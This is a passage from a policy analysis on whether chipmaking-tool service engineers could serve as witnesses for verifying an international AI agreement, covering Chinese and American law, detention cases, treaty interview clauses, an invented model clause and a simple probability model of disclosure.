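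China would find it harder to reject a request under a treaty it had joined. Article 4 of Decree 835 mentions treaties as one way to settle competing claims of jurisdiction. The decree's official English title, in the State Council of China's *State Council Gazette Issue No.12 Serial No.1911* (2026), also uses "unlawful" where other translations use "improper", and a request that followed the treaty could hardly be unlawful. China might still argue that a particular request went beyond what it had agreed to.

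It is unclear how strictly China will enforce the decrees. The law firm Fangda notes that the commerce ministry issued China's first formal blocking order against American measures on 2 May 2026, but under older rules. Private lawsuits may be as great a threat. Another law firm, Zhong Lun, mentions a Nanjing case in which a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign company that had suspended payments because of a third country's sanctions.

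An engineer who answered a verifier without China's consent would probably face the following risks.

| Law | Local hire in China | Visiting engineer who has gone home |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law | Questioning, an exit ban, detention or prosecution | Arrest or deportation if she returns |
| State Secrets Law | Prosecution if officials treat the fab as secret | The same risk on her next visit, even if nobody had told her it was secret |
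| Data Security Law | A fine for handing over records stored in China | Little risk if she relies on memory or on records that left China lawfully |
| Decree 834 | Questions about what her employer reported, and loss of her job if China bans its business | Suspension of her visa, and perhaps questions in her own country |
| Decree 835 | A duty to ask for permission before helping with a measure China has judged improper | A place on the list, with a ban on entering or working in China |

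A visiting engineer could avoid most of these risks by never going back. But an engineer who specializes in one type of scanner might lose a lot of income that way, because China is a large part of the market.

### Employees whom governments have detained

China has detained at least 17 Japanese citizens on suspicion of espionage since 2014. In March 2023 officers in Beijing detained a senior employee of Astellas, a Japanese drug company, shortly before he was due to return to Japan. He had worked in China for about two decades and had held a leading post in the Japanese chamber of commerce there. Prosecutors charged him in August 2024, and a court sentenced him in July 2025 to three and a half years in prison.

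The trial was closed to the public. Japanese media later reported that the court had found that the defendant supplied information to a Japanese intelligence service for payment, but nobody outside the court can check the evidence. Other foreign employees could learn little from the case about which conversations were safe, and a vendor could not promise its engineers that they would not be prosecuted if they only talked about machines.

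Another case is closer to the work of a service engineer. In December 2023 officers in Hefei detained a South Korean engineer who had worked for Samsung and then for the Chinese memory maker CXMT, reportedly on suspicion of passing chip information to South Korea. They formally arrested him in May 2024. His family said he had no access to important technology, and when the case became public in October 2024, neither government had released any evidence. He worked for a chipmaker, not an equipment vendor, but his case shows that knowledge of a Chinese fab can be enough to attract suspicion.

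Hans Bühler's case is more revealing, because the facts came out later. Bühler was a salesman for Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. Iran arrested him in Tehran in March 1992 and accused him of spying for the United States and Germany. Interrogators questioned him for nine months about whether his company had weakened its machines. Iran released him in January 1993 for about $1 million. Crypto AG then dismissed him and asked him to repay the money.

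In 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported, based on internal histories of the operation, that the American and German intelligence services had secretly owned Crypto AG since 1970 and had rigged its machines. Iran was therefore right to suspect the company, but Bühler seems to have known nothing of the arrangement, and Iran never proved that he was a spy.

If a vendor secretly agreed to report on its customers, as ASML allegedly offered to do, engineers who knew nothing about the agreement could be interrogated about it, as Bühler was, and might not be believed. An open reporting duty would let engineers know the risk before they travelled, but it would also give a suspicious government a reason to treat all of them as informants.

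The known cases are few compared with the thousands of people who work for foreign companies in China without trouble. But a handful of arrests may be enough to keep the rest quiet, because a local hire cannot tell what would get her arrested.

### Keeping engineers away from the secret

Punishing an engineer draws attention to what she said, so a host state would probably rather keep her from seeing the undeclared fab at all. It has several ways to do this, all of which ordinary companies also use for their own reasons.

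The host state's first option is to restrict where the engineer goes. Escorts and closed areas work well for routine jobs but badly for difficult faults. The Leningrad shipyard, for example, had to let in the specialist from Kongsberg.

A state can also insist on local hires. This would hardly look strange in China, where ASML already has local support sites. Since the American withdrawal of 2022, advanced Chinese fabs have had good reason to prefer engineers whom a foreign government cannot recall.

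Customers can do more of the maintenance themselves. Vendors already train them to some extent, and a fab can hire former vendor employees. Parts are harder to replace than engineers. Chinese fabs could stockpile parts or turn to outside maintenance companies. But according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, these companies may struggle to fully replace the original vendor on high-end tools, which depend on precision components and proprietary software.

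A state can avoid the vendor from the start by buying second-hand tools. The dealer may know the buyer only as a trading company, and the vendor may know only that the machine has left its previous site. But the state can buy only what others are selling, and a used scanner can arrive without the software or optics the buyer needs.

A host state that used only domestic tools would not need foreign service engineers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese companies. The rule seems to serve industrial policy, but it also reduces the number of foreigners with a reason to enter.

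| Method | Cost to the host state | What an outsider could still notice |
|---|---|---|
| Escorts and closed areas | Slower repairs, and exceptions for difficult faults | Which doors stayed shut, and how the rules changed between visits |
| Local hires only | Less help from specialists abroad | Fewer visas and flights, and repeated refusals of visitors |
| The fab's own staff | Training, more stoppages and a lower share of working chips | Large parts orders with few service visits, and recruitment of former vendor staff |
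| Second-hand tools | Older models, missing parts and little support | A dealer's records, and a scanner that vanishes from its last address |
| Domestic tools | Fewer machines and probably lower quality | Imports of foreign components for the toolmaker |

A careful state would combine these methods. It could let foreign vendors service a declared fab as usual and equip the undeclared one with second-hand and domestic tools that its own staff would maintain. The foreign engineers would then have nothing to conceal and could report little beyond any missing parts or reassigned colleagues they had noticed.

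### How long can tools run without their vendor?

IO+ estimates that without ASML's maintenance, the share of working chips would fall within 12 to 18 months. This is plausible, but IO+ gives no measurements to support it. The estimate also does not imply that the machines would stop, only that more of the chips they produce would be defective.

The best available test is the American vendors' withdrawal, which has now lasted four years. SMIC nonetheless made the 7-nanometre-class processor for a Huawei phone that went on sale in August 2023, ten months after the vendors left. According to IO+, Huawei's Ascend AI chips still come from Chinese fabs that use DUV scanners. The fabs therefore kept American etching, deposition and measuring tools running for much longer than 18 months, or replaced them as they failed.

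This does not show that a fab could manage without ASML. Engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron were still allowed to work in these fabs, and a scanner is probably harder to maintain than an etcher. The fabs may also have bought American parts through dealers. Nobody outside the fabs knows how much output they lost.

A new fab is more vulnerable to losing outside engineers. In October 2018 the United States cut off Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company preparing to make memory chips. Foreign vendors soon withdrew their engineers, and within months the company had reportedly stopped production. It had not finished tuning its production line, so its own staff had little experience running it. A state that wanted to build an undeclared fab might therefore need outside help most in the first year, unless it brought in staff from a working fab.

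Falling quality would matter less to a secret fab than to a commercial one. A cluster of 5,000 AI processors takes fewer than 200 wafers if half the chips work, and about 830 if only a tenth do. A company with so few working chips would go bankrupt, but a government could accept using the extra wafers to keep the fab secret. A verifier therefore could not count on poor maintenance to force the fab to close or call the vendor.

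### Stockpiled scanners and Chinese ones

China has prepared for a loss of supply. Its chipmakers bought DUV machines worth more than 13 billion dollars between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+, and CXMT and YMTC have put some of theirs in storage. A stored scanner can replace one that fails or supply spare parts. The stockpile would therefore let fabs run longer without ASML, although it is unclear how many machines are still in their crates.

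China's own DUV scanners are only beginning to arrive. *The Information* reported in July that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-backed company that has absorbed teams from older Chinese lithography companies, planned to make about five immersion scanners in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) compares these numbers with the 95 DUV systems China imported in 2025. Even the 2027 target is about a fifth of that, although the import figure may include simpler scanners that do not print through water.

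On these figures, China cannot yet replace ASML across its industry. But a single undeclared pilot line might need only one or two domestic scanners, and no foreign vendor would hold their serial numbers or receive their data. Early machines tend to be unreliable, so Aishengna's engineers would probably have to spend a lot of time on site. A verifier would want them as witnesses more than anyone else, but would also find them the hardest to reach.

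ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that the pressure the MATCH Act would put on foreign vendors would accelerate China's development of competing technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Dassen has an obvious interest in that argument, and the article appeared in Chinese state media, but Chinese fabs that could no longer get ASML's machines serviced would certainly have more reason to tolerate the faults of a domestic one.

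### The reported EUV prototype

Reuters' account of the EUV machine in Shenzhen most clearly shows how a state might use a vendor's former engineers while hiding them from the vendor. According to Reuters, the team included recently retired ASML engineers and scientists of Chinese origin. Recruiters offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan, and some recruits received identity cards in false names to use inside the compound. One of them recognised former ASML colleagues who were also working under aliases.

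The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light. The builders took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that concealed the final buyer. Reuters' sources said the government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Verdict reports that sources compared the project to the Manhattan Project. In 2026, kdwalmsley's *Chip Wars Update* still described the machine as being in testing, but a personal blog is weak evidence of its progress.

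Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and no independent expert appears to have inspected the machine. If the account is accurate, a verifier could not find these engineers by searching for familiar names on a factory's staff list. It would do better to start with ASML's list of former specialists and check which had moved to China and could no longer be traced. Many people on the list would have retired or changed careers, and data protection law would limit what ASML could share.

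The secrecy was also incomplete. Less than a year after the team finished the machine, someone told Reuters about its size, the bonuses and the false names. A project that needs hundreds of specialists depends on many people keeping quiet, and some may talk even when Chinese law makes talking very dangerous. A verifier could hope for a similar leak from an undeclared fab but could hardly plan on one.

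### Foreign engineers in American fabs

The United States could also keep foreign engineers out of a fab it wanted to hide, most simply by refusing them visas. The president can suspend the entry of any group of foreigners whose arrival he judges harmful to the country, and the Supreme Court upheld a broad use of this power in 2018.

An immigration raid in September 2025 showed how quickly officials can remove a foreign workforce. Officials detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Koreans, at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Many had come to install equipment. American visa rules permit some foreigners to install and repair machines that their company has sold to an American customer, but officials said the detainees had broken the terms of their stay or were working illegally. Almost all of the South Koreans flew home within about a week. Hyundai expected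 a delay of at least two to three months, which gives some idea of what a host state could lose by excluding service engineers, although the raid had nothing to do with secrecy.

A host state could also use export rules to exclude engineers. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to her country. A fab without a licence could cite this rule to keep a foreign engineer away from certain tools. A production line for secret military chips could admit only American citizens with security clearances.

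An engineer who talked could also face prosecution. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, and acting in the United States under a foreign government's direction without notifying the attorney general carries up to ten. These laws would apply to her more clearly if the verifier were a foreign government than if it were an international body. Unlike the Astellas employee's colleagues, she could count on a lawyer of her own choosing and, in most circumstances, a public trial. The government could still withhold classified evidence or ask the judge to close part of the hearing.

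The United States could replace visiting foreign engineers more easily than China could while keeping the vendors' service. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam are American, and ASML has staff in Arizona who support EUV machines, so the government could ask each company to send American citizens. A Dutch verifier could still ask ASML's headquarters for its service records, but the engineers who had seen the fab would live under the law of the state hiding it, as local hires do in China.

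### Would a refusal be a warning sign?

If a declared fab turned a vendor's engineers away, a verifier might reasonably suspect that it was hiding a forbidden production line or the fact that it had moved tools elsewhere. But there are many innocent reasons to refuse a visit.

The engineer's own government may have forbidden the work, as Washington did in 2022. Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* reported Dutch plans to let some of ASML's service licences lapse. Those plans cannot have taken full effect, because ASML is still allowed to service advanced Chinese fabs. Even so, a fab that had heard of the plans would have had good reason to train its own staff.

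A customer may also be protecting an ordinary trade secret, arguing with the vendor over a bill, or saving money with a cheaper repair company. It may fear that a visiting engineer would break Chinese data law, or prefer Chinese tools because the government wants it to.

A single refusal would be weak evidence of cheating. In an invented example, a verifier monitors 1,000 declared fabs, 20 of which are cheating. Eighteen of the cheating fabs refuse service visits. So do 196 of the 980 honest fabs, or one in five, for reasons like those above. Only 18 of the 214 refusals, about 8%, come from cheating fabs. A refusal therefore raises the chance that a particular fab is cheating from 2% to about 8%, which justifies some questions but not an accusation.

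The share of suspicions that are right depends mostly on how often honest fabs refuse service engineers. If American or Dutch rules ended service at every Chinese fab, the verifier couldn't use the absence of engineers to tell honest fabs from dishonest ones. If a treaty guaranteed that service at declared fabs was legal and protected commercial secrets, fewer honest fabs would refuse. If one in fifty refused instead of one in five, the verifier would see about 20 innocent refusals and 18 guilty ones, so nearly half of its suspicions would be right.

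The verifier would have more reason to investigate a fab that admitted the same engineer for years and then closed a single building to her than one that has never used foreign service. Continued orders for parts would add to the suspicion, because they suggest that the machines are still running somewhere. The verifier could ask whether the fab would accept a different engineer, or one from a neutral country. A customer worried about one government's spies might agree to that, but one with something to hide would need another reason to refuse.

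An entirely undeclared fab would never appear among the refusals, because no vendor would know to ask for a visit. Its owner would be more likely to reveal the fab by hiring a vendor's former staff or buying parts for scanners it was not supposed to have.

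## Interview clauses in existing treaties and draft AI agreements

A treaty could make it harder for a host state to silence engineers if its members agreed in advance who may question them, where, and in whose presence. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview people, and the nuclear safeguards system includes a duty to report equipment exports. Draft AI agreements borrow from both, but they focus mostly on AI researchers and data centres, not on the people who repair chipmaking tools.

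### Who counts as "facility personnel"?

Under the Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview "any facility personnel" to establish relevant facts, with representatives of the inspected state present. Those representatives can object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists that it is relevant, the team puts the question in writing and the state replies instead of the employee. The inspectors can note in their report that the state refused an interview or blocked an answer.

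*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites this right as a precedent for interviewing AI researchers. It is a weaker precedent for interviewing a visiting service engineer, because the convention does not define "facility personnel". The word "any" favours a broad reading, and a contractor who keeps a plant running may know more about it than many of its employees. But "personnel" usually means an organisation's own staff. The convention's rules on alleged chemical attacks separately let inspectors interview eyewitnesses, which suggests that the drafters used a broader term when they wanted to include people other than staff.

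The right to interview would probably cover an engineer who was repairing a machine when the inspectors arrived. It almost certainly would not cover one who had flown home, because it applies during an inspection and the inspected state could not produce her. If she spent ten days a year in the fab, inspectors arriving on a random day would have less than a 3% chance of finding her. They would be much more likely to meet a local hire, who would have to answer in front of her own government's officials.

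The convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of a suspect site, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power. Under a similar rule in an AI treaty, interviewers could visit an undeclared fab, but only after someone had told them where it was.

The UN Security Council gave inspectors a much stronger right to interview people in Iraq. Resolution 1441 of November 2002 let them question anyone in private, inside or outside the country, and help witnesses leave with their families. Hans Blix, by then the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council on 7 March 2003 that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted the team's terms. Permission to speak privately was evidently not enough to make most witnesses feel safe. The inspectors left Iraq later that month without having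 interviewed anyone abroad.

### Export reports as a model

A reporting duty would give a verifier some of the same facts without putting a witness at risk. Under the nuclear Additional Protocol, states report equipment exports every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end. On the same schedule, if a Dutch vendor shipped a scanner on 1 January, the verifier might not learn of it until 30 May. That would still be well before chips from a new production line reached the market.

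The duty applies only to listed equipment. The nuclear list consists of items specially designed or prepared for nuclear use, so it would probably have missed Matrix Churchill's ordinary lathes. Lithography scanners would be easy to list because they have few other uses. Vacuum pumps would be harder because many industries buy them, and listing every pump would produce more reports than the verifier could handle.

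Export reports would also miss tools that a state makes for itself. For nuclear equipment, the protocol partly fills this gap by requiring states to describe the scale of operations at each place that makes certain items, such as centrifuge rotor tubes. An equivalent rule for chipmaking equipment would require China to describe production at Shanghai Aishengna, the company that makes its immersion scanners. To find an undeclared fab, the verifier would also need to know where each scanner went.

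### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a full treaty text with commentary. The institute is an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition and are the first members of its Executive Council, and a technical body coordinates verification.

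Under Article VI, the coalition would monitor AI chip production from fabrication onwards, and production must stop at any plant that it cannot monitor. Members may sell chipmaking equipment to one another only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously. The article does not mention servicing that equipment, and it leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that negotiators would have to write.

Article IX provides for interviews with people who have worked on restricted AI research or now work in related fields. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own state could oversee them to prevent misconduct. Scher and colleagues consider also monitoring individual engineers who design and manufacture chips, but suggest that monitoring the companies would be cheaper. Their rough estimate of a million employees at the relevant hardware companies includes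 ASML's 44,000, and therefore its service engineers, though the commentary does not discuss them separately.

The draft also restricts research that advances AI chip fabrication. A service engineer who had upgraded a scanner or helped a customer tune its process might fear that interviewers would treat her as a suspect. A treaty would have to make clear that ordinary service work was legal, or she would have a reason to say as little as possible.

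Article X, on whistleblowers, fits a service engineer better. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers and anyone else with material information who reports a violation in good faith. Members may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them, and must offer them and their families asylum. Confidentiality agreements that would prevent a protected report have no force.

However, the same article requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Another paragraph allows the body to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. It is unclear which rule would prevail if a Chinese engineer reported a hidden Chinese fab. Even if the body removed her name, Chinese officials might be able to identify her from a report that described one machine on one date.

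China could also block the inspection that an engineer's report was meant to trigger, because a challenge inspection needs the unanimous approval of the Executive Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty that relied on engineers' tips would work much better under the chemical convention's rule, but the United States and China would be less likely to accept it.

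An appendix on finding hidden data centres comes closest to naming vendors' staff, listing "hardware vendors" among the people officials might interview, along with AI researchers, data centre operators and technicians who install cooling systems. Scher and colleagues rate interviews as very useful to a government looking for all but the smallest clusters of chips on its own territory, but only somewhat useful to foreign verifiers. They rate whistleblower programmes as somewhat useful to the government and very useful to foreign verifiers, because a whistleblower can tell foreigners about places they could not otherwise reach. The same reasoning would apply to a fab.

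### Other proposals for interviews and whistleblowers

Scher and Thiergart's plan for inspecting fabs includes cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees, which presumably means the fab's own staff. They think such inspections could begin within a year. They would interview AI developers on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety. The same arrangement would suit service engineers.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who could contribute to advanced AI, chip design or chip fabrication, to confirm that none has joined a secret national project. A vendor's former lithography specialists would be obvious candidates. Scher and Thiergart think building a secret chip supply chain would be so difficult that whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect one. The leak about the reported EUV project in Shenzhen partly supports this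 view, although it came only after the team had finished the prototype.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes six ways to check compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. All three take advantage of how hard it is to keep a large group silent. Interviews can work even if nobody intends to disclose anything, because several people telling the same lie may contradict one another.

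Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the verifier. A similar arrangement would solve a problem specific to service engineers, who normally can't tell whether a fab is on the host state's list of declared fabs. If an engineer could check that list in confidence, she would know whether she had worked at a site that was missing from it. Baker and colleagues also suggest that verifiers meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to keep a potential whistleblower away from the verifiers.

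They mention "supplier company staff" as possible whistleblowers, but only in a note on who might know about the development of an AI model. Their example of an underwater data centre is closer to chipmaking. A state might build one to hide it from satellites, but would need one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose staff could talk. An undeclared fab that needed ASML, KLA or Tokyo Electron would have the same weakness.

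Baker and colleagues are cautious about how well these measures would work, because a state could share the secret only with a small group that it had vetted and kept under surveillance. They would also limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions to protect legitimate secrets.

Scher compares 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. Among the methods for finding secret projects, he ranks whistleblowers first, followed by two forms of intelligence gathering, with interviews fourth. To monitor chip fabrication, he proposes relying on the chipmakers, because they can see whether a new chip is better than the treaty allows. A chipmaker hiding a fab for its government would be a poor source.

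None of these four proposals names toolmakers' service engineers in its main passages on interviews, whistleblowers and chip production. The omission probably reflects the proposals' focus on AI research and data centres, not a judgement that such engineers would make bad witnesses. Scher wrote or co-wrote three of the four, so their agreement that interviews and whistleblowers are useful is weaker evidence than it seems.

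### A clause for service engineers

The following clause is an invented example that no government or institute has proposed. It combines ideas from these proposals with rules meant to deal with the pressures on service engineers.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Persons covered | Anyone who has installed, moved, maintained, repaired or upgraded a listed tool in the past ten years, in person or remotely. This includes former staff, contractors and dealers' engineers |
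| Facts reportable | Vendors report the model, serial number and site of each tool and the dates of their work. Interviewers may also ask about neighbouring tools, closed areas and missing parts, but not about recipes, chip designs or prices |
| Place of interview | A country outside the host state that the engineer accepts. The host state must let her travel |
| Who attends | The engineer, two interviewers of different nationalities, an interpreter if needed, and an adviser of her choice. Her employer and officials of the host state stay out |
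| Confidentiality | The verifier stores her name separately from her evidence and gives it to no government without her consent |
| Protection | No member may punish her, her family or her employer. Members offer her residence and replace lost income, and prosecutors may not use her answers against her |
| Refused access | If a customer or the host state turns away an engineer who was due to work on a listed tool, the vendor tells the verifier within 14 days and passes on any reason given |

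Vendors' customer contracts would also need an exception allowing these disclosures. Even then, each part of the clause would face serious objections.

**Persons covered.** The clause would apply to thousands of people, many of whom left the industry years ago and never agreed to help a verifier. It would be cheaper and less intrusive to monitor companies instead, as Scher and colleagues suggest for chip manufacturing. But a vendor's service files don't show where engineers work after they leave, and former ASML staff reportedly helped build the Shenzhen prototype. Former employees may also speak more freely, as Kumagai did after leaving his trading company. The verifier could limit interviews to people who might know about a suspect site.

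**Reportable facts.** A host state could fairly call a register of chip tools a list of military targets, because Article XII of the institute's draft would allow members, as a last resort, to use force against AI hardware in a state that was breaking the agreement. To reduce this danger, a vendor could compare its service records with the list of declared fabs and report only the sites missing from the list. It could deposit the other records in encrypted form. Scher and Thiergart describe such a method, cryptographic escrow, in which a party commits to a full set of information and later unlocks selected parts. The verifier could ask the vendor to unlock a few randomly chosen records to check that those sites were on the declared list.

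**Place of interview.** An unexplained trip abroad could reveal who the witness was. The verifier could instead interview engineers during the training courses they already attend in other countries, and choose many of the interviewees at random so that an invitation revealed nothing about the engineer. A host state might respond by cancelling the courses, but the vendor would notice. The verifier would still be unable to interview local hires who never travel.

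**Who attends.** Interviewers might ask about unrelated military secrets or try to recruit the engineer as a spy. This is presumably why the Chemical Weapons Convention puts officials in the room and the institute's draft permits oversight by the researcher's own state. An agreed list of topics and a sealed recording that a neutral judge could review after a complaint would each give the host state some protection. An official in the room would protect the state's secrets better, but hardly any locally hired engineer would describe an undeclared fab in front of one.

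**Confidentiality.** The accused state could not challenge the honesty of a witness it could not identify, and a rival government might plant a false story. The verifier should therefore use her evidence only to decide where to look, and impose no penalty based on it. The state could disprove a false report by letting the verifier into the building. Secrecy would protect her less if only two or three people had visited the site, so the verifier might have to wait for a second source before challenging the state.

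A promise not to punish the engineer might not protect her, since a state already breaking the treaty by hiding a fab might break that promise too. Asylum would do little for relatives who could not leave, and no treaty wording fully solves that problem. Money could help her start again elsewhere. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. Rewards on that scale could encourage people to invent stories, and Scher and colleagues warn that the rewards might be seen as paying citizens to betray their country. Replacing only lost income would reduce both risks but give her less reason to come forward.

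Vendors would dislike reporting customers for refusing access when the cause might be a billing dispute, and a single refusal is weak evidence of cheating. The verifier could therefore keep each notice on record and act only on a pattern, such as two vendors losing access to the same building within a month. The 14 days would give the vendor and customer time to settle a minor dispute first.

### Forty engineers or four

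How likely is it that at least one engineer would disclose an undeclared fab? Suppose that *n* engineers know about it and each has a probability *p* of telling the verifier within a year. If their decisions are independent, the probability of at least one disclosure is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody has measured *p*, the chance that an engineer talks, so the numbers here are invented. If each of 40 engineers independently has a 3% chance of talking, the chance that all stay silent is 0.97^40, or about 30%, which gives the verifier about a 70% chance of hearing from someone. With only four engineers, that chance falls to about 11%. A host state could therefore greatly reduce the verifier's chance of hearing from anyone by admitting few people to the fab, as Baker and colleagues' warning about small, vetted groups suggests.

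The result also depends heavily on the 3% chance that each engineer talks. If a colleague's arrest frightened the 40 engineers enough to cut that chance to 0.3% each, the verifier's chance would again be about 11%.

The weakest assumption is that the engineers decide independently. Engineers at one fab may share an employer, a manager and a legal system. The host state may have chosen all of them for their loyalty, and one arrest could frighten them all. If nobody has shown them the list of declared fabs, they may also all fail to recognize an undeclared one.

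If there is a 50% chance that the host state silences all the engineers at once, and they otherwise decide independently as before, the verifier's chance of a disclosure falls by half.

| Engineers who know | All decide independently | Even chance that the state silences all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 6% |
| 40 | 70% | 35% |
| 400 | Almost 100% | 50% |

The verifier could make detection nearly certain by adding more witnesses if they were independent, but a shared risk of silence would cap the chance of detection at 50%, however many engineers knew. Waiting would not help much either if the silence lasted. Over three years, 40 independent engineers would give about a 97% chance of disclosure, but the shared risk would reduce it to about 49%.

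Part of the fall from 70% to 35% occurs because each engineer's average chance of talking has dropped from 3% to 1.5%. If forty engineers each had a 1.5% chance of talking, independently of one another, the verifier would still have about a 45% chance of hearing from at least one. The remaining fall, from 45% to 35%, occurs because the engineers all go silent at the same time.

A verifier could recover much of the loss by finding witnesses whom the host state could not silence together. If 20 of the 40 engineers are local hires and 20 are visitors who have gone home, the state still has an even chance of silencing all the local hires, but it can't reach the visitors. The chance of at least one disclosure rises from 35% to about 58%, with the same number of engineers and the same 3% chance that each would disclose if not silenced.

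The visitors would also need to be independent of one another. If all 20 worked for one Dutch vendor, its head office could order them to stay silent, which would be as effective as an arrest in China. It would be safer to rely on visitors from several vendors with different home states, and safer still to rely on former employees, since no head office could give them orders.
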